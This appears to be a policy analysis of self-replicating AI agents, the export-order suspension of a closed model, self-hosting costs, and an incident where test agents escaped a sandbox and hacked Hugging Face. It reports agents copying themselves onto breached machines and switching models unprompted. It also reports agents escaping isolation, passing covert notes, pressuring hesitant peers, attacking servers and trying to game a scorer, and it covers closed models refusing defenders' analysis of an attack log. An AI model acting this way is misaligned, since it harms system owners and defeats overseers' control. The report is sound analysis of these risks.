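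The open-weight agents, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen models, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents couldn't, because their weights stay on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* suggests that every successful model copied its own weights, which is wrong for Claude and GPT.

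| Agent's model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |

Qwen3.5-122B's rate fell to 9 per cent when a copy attacked a second target and to 6 per cent at a third, so Palisade reports a range of 6 to 19 per cent for the model.

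Leaving out refusals makes sense for a self-hosted model, because its owner can reword the request or train the refusals away. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 per cent of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78 per cent against the third, so its refusals were not a dependable barrier. For a closed model, the last column is also informative, because a refusal can alert the provider.

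Qwen3.6-27B needs only one A100, a data-centre processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and Palisade says it matches GPT-5.4. The comparison is loose because there were so few runs that either model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 50 per cent. GPT-5.4 also had to install a much larger model, while Qwen3.6-27B had a second agent to do the installing.

Breaking into the target was easier than getting a copy of the model running on it. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Most of the improvement up to Opus 4.6 therefore came from installing and starting the model, which is ordinary work for a programming agent. A developer could train a model to refuse break-ins but could hardly withhold the ability to set up software, because customers pay for that.

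Palisade also ran a chain outside the isolated environments. Given a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different flaw. The researchers had configured every machine so that the same name led to the next target, so no copy had to find one itself. They stopped the chain after three copies, with the last one still working.

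### One account to close, or every copy to find

An agent that runs on Claude can also spread to other machines, because its framework is a small program that is easy to copy. But every copy still sends its requests to Anthropic, which could stop a hundred of them by closing one account. An operator with stolen keys or several providers has more accounts to use, but a handful of companies still control them.

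When each copy of an agent has its own weights, defenders can't stop them all by cutting one connection, so they have to find and clean each machine. If they have a 99 per cent chance of removing each of 100 copies, the chance that at least one survives is about 63 per cent. The same calculation applies to the user who rephrases a dangerous question a hundred times. Each extra copy makes it more likely that one escapes the defenders, whereas an ordinary agent that repeats an action gives the provider watching it more chances to catch it.

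The defenders can still win without catching every copy at once. The number of copies shrinks if each one makes, on average, fewer than one further copy before somebody removes it. For a copy that makes $m$ attempts in that time, each with a chance $s$ of success, the average is

$$R = ms.$$

Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy would make 240 attempts in that time, so copies would multiply at any success rate above 1 in 240, or about 0.4 per cent. The lowest rate for Qwen3.5-122B is 14 times that. But this calculation assumes that each copy can reach 240 machines with suitable processors. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable machines of any kind would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

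### Closed agents that install open models

Opus 4.6 installed Qwen far more reliably than the Qwen models did. In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish models, instead of copying the files it already had. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often.

So an agent on a closed API doesn't need to steal its own weights to leave a model running where its provider can't stop it. If Anthropic closed the account an hour later, the Qwen copies would keep running. Anthropic would have to stop the agent during the installation, and a provider that stops agents at the earlier rate of 0.1 per day has only about a 0.4 per cent chance of doing so within an hour. It would help more if the agent refused at the start. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, but a third of the others still ended in a working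 copy.

Agents may also replace their underlying models without being told to. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular saw one do so.

The copies that Claude leaves behind run Qwen and have only Qwen's abilities, but Palisade's most dramatic figure doesn't seem to account for this. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes an online simulator, built by Palisade, in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, given unlimited targets. That is about the number expected if every copy tried once every 45 minutes and succeeded 81 per cent of the time, since $1.81^{16}$ is roughly 13,300. If the original Opus agent keeps its 81 per cent success rate but the copies succeed only 19 per cent of the time, the same twelve hours produce about 65 copies.

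Agents can make such copies from weights that are already public, whatever developers release next. Keeping a new model closed doesn't stop an agent from installing Qwen3.6-27B, and removing the files from Hugging Face wouldn't erase the copies people have already downloaded. A new open model therefore adds to the existing risk only to the extent that its copies are more capable or easier to run than the old ones.

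Qwen3.5-35B produced no working copies in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size, Qwen3.6-35B, produced four in 31. The numbers are small, but one new release may have been enough to go from failing to sometimes succeeding on the same hardware.

### The worm in Import AI 467

Clark wrote in *Import AI 467* that "Self-sustaining and self-replicating AI viruses are here". He was describing *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. The researchers built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, around an unnamed open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one A100 GPU.

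The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. By the end of a run it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent. It succeeded in 44 per cent of its attempts to take control of a machine, and 88 per cent of those successes led to a working copy, with the help of ready-made installation tools. About 39 per cent of attempts therefore produced a copy. Clark's own estimate, from slightly different figures, is about 37 per cent. The worm reached a larger share of the network because its copies kept returning to machines that had resisted earlier attempts.

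Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have a processor that could run the model. Copies on the other machines sent their queries to a copy on a machine with such a processor. Palisade's agents can replicate only onto machines with suitable processors, and this design eases that limit.

The 62 per cent figure is for the spread of the framework, not the weights. To save hardware, Guan and colleagues ran the model for all the copies on a shared pool of processors, so the worm depended on a central service in these runs. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a captured machine in 69 per cent of 32 attempts. Together, the results make a self-sufficient worm plausible, but the researchers didn't run one across the whole network for a week.

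The worm also exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training ended. It read published descriptions of them and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An open-weight model therefore doesn't become harmless as its knowledge ages, if somebody keeps giving it new information.

Guan and colleagues call provider-side controls "structurally irrelevant" to such a worm. They are right about a worm that runs only on published weights. The cost of hardware, one of the external controls, doesn't limit it either, because it uses its victims' processors. But the tested worm was slow, taking about five days to reach half of the network, and it made no attempt to hide. Every machine had a planted weakness and could reach every other one, and none had antivirus or an active firewall. A divided and monitored network would presumably have slowed the worm further.

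### The objections to Palisade's study

Futurism quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the results to look far less frightening on a real company's network with even moderate monitoring. Palisade concedes that its targets each had one easy flaw, lacked ordinary defences and kept login details where real websites rarely do. Air and colleagues reply that hacking ability is advancing independently and that their main contribution is the replication that follows a break-in. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but the percentages are still a poor guide to success on real networks.

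Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses that the agents replicated because the researchers told them to. Palisade accepts this and says it measured ability, not inclination. The distinction matters less for criminal misuse, because a criminal would give the agents the same instruction. Jeff Watkins, a consultant quoted by Live Science, considers criminals the more immediate danger.

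The evidence is mixed for agents that have no such instruction. Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests. They also cite a 2025 study by Zhang and three co-authors, in which over half of the models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. An open-ended agent could come under similar pressure, since a goal with no end point is easier to pursue with more machines and no interruptions.

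O'Reilly also objects that copying the weights would be easy to detect. He compares sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in to swinging a ball and chain in a china shop. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models, that their agents moved the files in several different ways, and that copying takes under an hour while detection takes days. This answer is convincing for an AI company's servers but much less so for an ordinary office. Guan and colleagues' design would require fewer large transfers, because only machines with suitable processors need the weights.

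O'Reilly knew of no case of AI self-replication outside a laboratory. A lack of known cases means little for quiet misuse of a self-hosted model, because no provider keeps a log. But a spreading worm would reach many machines whose owners might notice it, so the lack of cases is better evidence that nobody had yet done this on a large scale. According to Digi24's *Un studiu a observat cum sistemele IA se pot autoreproduce*, O'Reilly also thought self-replication had been technically possible for months, and he credited Palisade with documenting it rather than discovering it.

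### Smaller models, cheaper machines

If small enough models could replicate, the scarcity of suitable processors would matter less. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes tests of this that Anthropic published in October 2026. The researchers split Google's open-weight, 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), the model produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token reply would take 21 minutes.

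In a separate test, agents had to spread across eight simulated Android devices and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, but it is far too large to run on a TV box. The smaller open-weight models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence. One with nine billion parameters installed a different published model, Llama 3.1 8B, on eight of nine types of device, according to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026). Open-weight models can thus substitute one published model for another, much as Claude did with Qwen.

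Anthropic expects a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the devices had no passwords and that the agents had orders to spread. He wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still "failed to demonstrate the headline". Anthropic calls the result an upper bound on real-world success. It also sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in warnings about open ones.

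Internet providers could disconnect infected homes, though no model provider could switch off such a network. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that quarantining customers removed 92 per cent of infections by Mirai, an earlier worm, within 14 days, compared with 74 per cent among customers who received no notice. At those rates, infections halve about every four days with quarantine and about every seven without it. Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days. If that means every five, the network would shrink with quarantine at the Mirai rate and grow without it.

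## Withdrawing a model in use: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5, its most capable publicly available model, for all customers worldwide, three days after releasing it. The US government had ordered the company to keep foreigners from using the model, and within about five hours Anthropic had shut the model down. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw it this way, so the episode is a good test of what that power is worth.

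### The order and its reversal

Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, to defend against hackers.

The order was a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real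 time, so it suspended access to both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

That evening, Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply, "Hi!", came just before 9:58 pm. A minute later, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, the script received an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8.

The letter didn't explain the security concern. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, this jailbreak added almost no risk beyond that posed by models already in circulation. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the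 claim is specific enough for others to check.

The government has said less about its reasons. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, but it covered foreigners from every country. It also did not specify which military uses the models made possible. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

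The department eased its controls on Mythos 5 first, letting a list of "trusted partners" use it without a licence in late June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after a suspension of almost 19 days. Lutnick wrote that his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

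By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also stops harmless coding requests more often than before. So Anthropic used two provider-side controls, first withdrawing the model and then patching its safeguards.

### What the agents did

People's agents kept working after Fable 5 was suspended. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 through Claude Code. While the model was available, 82.3 per cent of the code changes they proposed on GitHub with Claude's help named it. During the suspension only 0.9 per cent did, and 74.6 per cent named Opus 4.8. Each developer made 4.8 proposals a day before Fable 5's release and 5.0 during the suspension, including those that didn't mention Claude.

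The work did not get noticeably worse either. Projects accepted proposals within a week 1.4 percentage points more often when Fable 5 was available (margin of error: −1.4 to +4.3 points). Acceptance is a weak measure of quality, though, because the developers who proposed these changes accepted 95 per cent of a sample themselves. They were also doing work that Opus 4.8 could probably handle. Losing Fable 5 might have mattered more for an agent running a shop for a year.

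The withdrawal was very effective at removing one model's abilities, since use of Fable 5 fell almost to nothing within a day. It would have done much less to stop an agent that could work nearly as well with the next most capable model.

An agent with a list of fallback models can switch models without its owner's help. In OpenClaw, scheduled jobs can use the list too, according to OpenClaw's *Model failover*, so an agent running a job at night can switch without anyone noticing the problem first. Hermes Agent can switch to another provider in the middle of a session, according to Nous Research's *Fallback Providers*. OpenClaw Lab's *Failover* gives a sample list of Claude Opus 4.6, then an OpenAI model, then Llama 3.3 on the user's own machine. To stop an agent with that list, the government would have to cut off two companies' models and also stop Llama from running on a private computer.

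Some users may have moved to open-weight models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, tracked traffic through OpenRouter during the suspension. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6 per cent in the last week of June, while Z.ai's rose from nothing to 6.7 per cent. The article concludes that Z.ai's new GLM-5.2 took most of the share Anthropic lost.

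The article's own numbers make this doubtful. Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, almost 2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic. Anthropic's traffic was also higher at the end of June (about 5.6 trillion tokens a week) than in the week before Fable 5 came out (about 4.6 trillion). And Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the suspension, when a cheap and capable new model would have attracted users anyway.

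The article also considers whether agents' software switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.1 automatically because of the order. This can't explain much of the model's jump to 231 billion tokens on 16 June, because an agent that lost Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June would have switched that night, and GLM-5.1's traffic fell to 42 billion tokens on 13 June. Agents may have switched to other companies' models.

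Many users who lost Fable 5 didn't go back to it. In the two weeks after it returned, it was named in only 26.9 per cent of the proposals that Hua examined. Anthropic let subscribers use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July and charged separately for it after that, which probably explains part of the drop.

### If the weights had been public

Publishing Fable 5's weights would have come close to publishing Mythos 5, because the two share an underlying model and Fable 5's extra safeguards would not have lasted. If people had downloaded Fable 5 as often as gpt-oss-120b, which gets three million downloads a month, they would have downloaded it about 300,000 times in the three days before the letter arrived. Many of those would have been repeat downloads, and few people would have had the hardware to run the model, but Anthropic could not have withdrawn any of the copies.

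Customers on Amazon's Bedrock service also lost Fable 5, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), because Anthropic controlled access there. If the weights had been public, the order could still have ended Anthropic's own service just as fast, but every other host could have kept serving the model until somebody ordered it to stop. The kind of letter Commerce used notifies one specific company, so the department would have had to write to each host, and it would have had little power over hosts abroad.

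A host can drop a model when it wants to. LLM Gateway, which resells access to many companies' models, at one point switched off Fable 5 on both its Anthropic and its Bedrock routes and made its router skip the model, so customers' software couldn't fall back to it either. It attributed this to a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic and didn't mention the order. With an open model, a customer cut off like this could have moved to another host.

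The government could also have told Hugging Face to delete the files. That would have stopped some later downloads, perhaps including some by AI agents acting on their own, but not downloads from sites in other countries.

Companies that rent out processors could close the accounts of customers running the model, but they would first have to find those customers. A company could search its machines for files identical to the published ones, if its contracts and its customers' encryption allowed that. The search would miss copies that had been fine-tuned or compressed, because both change the files. The government could threaten to prosecute people who keep private copies, but that would do little to deter someone abroad or someone it couldn't identify.

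The law might not have allowed much of this. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and an essay in Harvard Law Review says even Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption. It would apply much more clearly to published weights. The essay also argues that giving someone the weights is probably an export, but answering a user's question probably isn't, because the user never sees the weights. On this reading, the government's case would have been strongest just before publication and weakest just after it. The essay adds that the rules don't cover cloud computing, which they treat as a service, so an order to a company renting out processors would be harder to defend.

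Recorded Future's *The Shift* discusses how such restrictions could affect GLM-5.2. Because the model's developer, Z.ai, is a Chinese company, the Commerce Department would have little power even over Z.ai's own service. It could order American hosts to stop serving the model, but people could still use it through Z.ai.

An irreversible release does protect users from a mistaken order. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the government took a model away from everyone for almost three weeks over something other models could already do. Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost it for two of those weeks. The order wouldn't have affected a shop owner whose agent ran on a downloaded model. Such an order also gives businesses a reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, and the more businesses do so, the less the next order will achieve.

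### What it costs to run a private copy

An agent that runs continuously needs a processor the whole time, so the owner of a private copy has to pay for every hour of the month.

The cost of running a model depends mostly on how much memory it needs. At one byte per parameter, a model needs about one gigabyte per billion parameters, plus some space for the text the agent is working on. Qwen3.6-27B, the small model in Palisade's experiment, needs about 27 gigabytes. Renting one A100 for a 730-hour month would cost $730 to $1,460 at Palisade's figure of $1 to $2 an hour, which is about what one demanding OpenClaw user reported paying for Claude.

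Owning the hardware can be much cheaper. Compressing the same model to half a byte per parameter makes it somewhat less accurate, but it then takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. If the computer draws 400 watts and electricity is 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the computer all month costs about $58, plus the price of the card.

Large models are far more expensive. DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that its eight processors cost $256,000, which comes to about $7,100 a month over three years, before servers and electricity. Eight cheaper A100s wouldn't be enough, because even the 80-gigabyte version would provide only 640 gigabytes of memory in total, less than the weights alone take up. Some later open-weight models are even larger.

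| Set-up for one agent running all month | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, compressed, on the owner's gaming card | $58 for electricity |
| Qwen3.6-27B on one rented A100 | $730 to $1,460 |
| DeepSeek v3 through DeepSeek's API | $500 to $1,000 |
| DeepSeek v3 on eight processors the owner has bought | $7,100, plus servers and electricity |

The API figure assumes the agent uses tokens as fast as the one in Vending-Bench and pays DeepSeek's early-2025 price. Self-hosting the large model for a single agent costs at least seven times as much. It would cost the shop's owner about $85,000 a year, more than Andon Labs thinks a good human strategy could earn in its simulated shop. A hobbyist like MJ Rathbun's operator presumably couldn't afford it either.

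A large company, an intelligence service or a profitable criminal group could afford this hardware. It can also serve many agents at once, so the API's price advantage shrinks as the number of agents grows. At these prices, running somewhere between 7 and 14 agents all day through the API would cost as much as the processors do. Criminals who steal access to other people's machines wouldn't pay for the hardware.

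### Depending on hosts

For now, most people who want an agent to run on a large open-weight model need a host, and much of this use passes through intermediaries such as OpenRouter. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that Chinese open-source developers account for more than half of OpenRouter's usage, up from about 2 per cent in mid-2025. Hosts could therefore cut off many agents if they acted together, although the figure doesn't measure what share of all open-model use is self-hosted.

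Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of a large open model's use goes through hosts, and that hosts handling 80 per cent of that use obey an order to stop serving it. This would end 72 per cent of all use. If half of that use then moved to hosts that ignored the order, the lasting reduction would be 36 per cent. By comparison, Fable 5's share of the proposals in Hua's study fell by about 99 per cent.

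The value of a partial reduction depends on the harm. If thousands of shop agents are posting fake reviews, stopping a third of them means roughly a third fewer fake reviews. But a spy agency that wants to break into a particular ministry needs only one working copy of the model, and it can afford the processors. Irreversibility therefore matters most for the operators who are hardest to deter by other means, and less for ordinary users, most of whom won't buy $256,000 worth of hardware to get around a ban when another model will do.

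Cheaper hardware and better small models would weaken the hosts' position. If the monthly cost of running a model as good as DeepSeek v3 halved every year, it would fall from $7,100 to $100, which a hobbyist could afford, in a little over six years. If it fell tenfold every year, that would take less than two. For some tasks the change may already have happened, since Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single processor, did roughly as well as GPT-5.4 in Palisade's experiment, though with an easier installation.

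## The closed developer as the source: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents ran on two closed OpenAI models, and OpenAI itself had launched them to test how well the models could hack. Nobody outside the company could download either model, and the one that carried out most of the break-in wasn't available even through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's controls on its customers, such as refusing requests and closing accounts, did nothing to protect Hugging Face because no customer was involved.

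### A test that many agents couldn't pass

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure what the models could do without them. It meant to keep each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no internet access. The main model was an internal research prototype trained to be highly persistent, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol.

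An ExploitGym task has a definite end, unlike the shop agent's goal, but some of the tasks may be impossible, and an agent that won't give up on an impossible task has, in practice, a goal with no end. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

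METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of what the agents did. Two of METR's staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and used AI agents to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents under test had escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software. About 1,200 of them also used that service to leave one another notes, and about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face.

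In *Switzerland’s Open AI Model Could Help Guard The Web*, Ibrahim quotes Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, who compared the agents to a student who hacks the teacher's laptop for the exam answers. OpenAI's report also describes agents looking for solutions online. But METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task. They kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got the flag, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

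Training had left the models with some restraint. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. A second agent hesitated over doing unauthorised harm, then went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. But METR looked at 533 agents that were already exchanging notes before the attack and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

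The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected with the test.

### Who noticed, and when

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings.

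| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents leave one another notes and reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm about an ExploitGym run. Staff investigate and let the run continue. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the software service, and takes it offline. |
| 7 July | The hacking evaluations resume. |
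| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own agents and blocks the evaluation. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model. |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own, using language models to sort its security alerts, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It couldn't tell who had sent them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) considered two possibilities, a jailbroken hosted model and an unrestricted open-weight one, and both were wrong. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

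OpenAI began its own investigation on 19 July, after an alarm about agents attacking its internal systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised it was investigating the same incident as Hugging Face. Identifying the source had taken nine days from the start of the break-in, and might have taken much longer if the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's systems.

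Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions during the attack. At the earlier odds of one in a thousand per call, OpenAI would almost certainly have noticed something if it had been monitoring them. It had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations.

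OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is believable, though OpenAI had improved its monitors with the incident in mind, which probably makes the result look better. Staff also have to act on an alert, and on 27 June OpenAI's staff had one and let the run continue.

### What OpenAI could do once it knew

After making the connection, OpenAI could act on every agent at once. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it reported shutting down all work using the prototype's family of models and locking away the weights, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the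 activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

If a stranger had been running the same agents on published weights, Hugging Face could still have caught them and cut them off, because it did both without OpenAI's help. But no company would have found the stolen credentials and called. The stranger could have tried again the next day, and nobody could have withdrawn the model. OpenAI's control over its model therefore helped potential victims after the attack much more than it helped Hugging Face during it.

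Identifying OpenAI as the source also made it possible to hold somebody responsible, but didn't guarantee legal action. Schneier asks why the authorities hadn't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew the source. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who believed there was "no malicious intent".

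A developer that plans to publish its weights also has to test the model first, and might switch off the safeguards to do so. Z.ai could have had the same accident with a GLM model. The incident is therefore better evidence that building and testing such agents is dangerous than that keeping models closed is.

Publishing the weights would let many more people make the same mistake, but on a smaller scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and let some reason for far longer than its products allow. METR estimates that analysing the transcripts alone used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

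In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. These precautions are part of the agent framework, so a careful self-hoster could set up something similar around an open-weight model, but a careless one might not bother and a criminal would have no reason to.

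### Refusals that stopped the defenders

Hugging Face's staff first tried to use closed models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Forlini, these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Tunstall says the models blocked every request, which is a stronger claim than the one in Hugging Face's report.

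The staff switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, which they ran on Hugging Face's own machines. Agents using the model reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, extracted traces that could identify the attackers elsewhere, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Speed matters against attackers like these agents, which went from running code on one server to controlling several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. But GLM-5.2 analyzed the full log of the attack, so it presumably did most of this analysis after the agents had lost access. It helped Hugging Face work out what to repair, but there's no sign that it stopped the attack. Hugging Face doesn't name the model that helped detect the attack.

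GLM-5.2 never refused SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks. This worried SaferAI, but it also made the model useful to Hugging Face. Running the model in-house also kept the log, which referred to stolen credentials, inside the company. A third-party host could have supplied the same model, but Hugging Face would have had to send it the log. A smaller company without suitable processors would have to choose between sending out its log and doing without the model.

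Closed providers could fix much of this by vetting defenders and relaxing the filters for them, but the defenders would have to apply before they were attacked and trust the provider with their data. Hugging Face, whose business is distributing open models, advises companies to have a capable self-hosted model ready before an incident. It adds that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

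### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, a group of technology companies published an open letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia and Microsoft led the group, according to Fortune (2026). The letter was a response to Moonshot's Kimi K3 rather than to the attack, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). It had 77 signatories within days, as PPC Land reports, and more than 270 by 3 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the letter and lists its signatories, including Hugging Face and OpenAI.

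Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) summarises the three measures he asked for instead: keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and safety-testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

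Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on, and critics accused Anthropic of protecting its closed-model business. The letter doesn't discuss autonomous agents, and some of its arguments apply to them better than others.

**Defenders' access.** The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and Hugging Face's experience supports them. Amodei doubts that openness will favour defence. In Anthropic's reply he gives the example of biology, where a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while defence takes years. That is a serious worry about dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't carry over easily to hacking agents, since Hugging Face shut its attackers out and rebuilt the affected machines within days. His doubt applies more to an organisation with no security staff, which would get little use from an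 open model that attackers could still use against it.

**Transparency.** Openness makes a model easier to study, but can make it harder to find out what a particular agent did. According to the letter, closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The warnings of May and June support this, because outsiders learned of them only when OpenAI chose to publish. METR also depended on OpenAI, which set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information, though METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions. METR couldn't query the main model either, so it couldn't rerun the same situation with small changes. Any researcher with enough hardware could do that with published weights. But METR's main evidence was the transcripts and messages, and with a self-hosted agent those records belong to the operator, who may have good reason to delete them.

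**Concentration of control.** The signatories also warn that a few closed models create single points of failure. Because OpenAI controlled everything, its decision on 27 June let a whole evaluation continue, and its decisions in July stopped every agent running on the prototype. A closed model also stays closed only while its developer's security holds, and on 19 July agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Andrei Kucharavy, head of security for the Swiss open model Apertus, told Ibrahim that the main problem is the lack of supervision of frontier labs, and pointed out that the recent incidents had all involved closed labs. The lack of supervision is real, but those labs also had the most capable agents. Their record can't show what will happen when open models reach the same level, which OpenAI expects soon.

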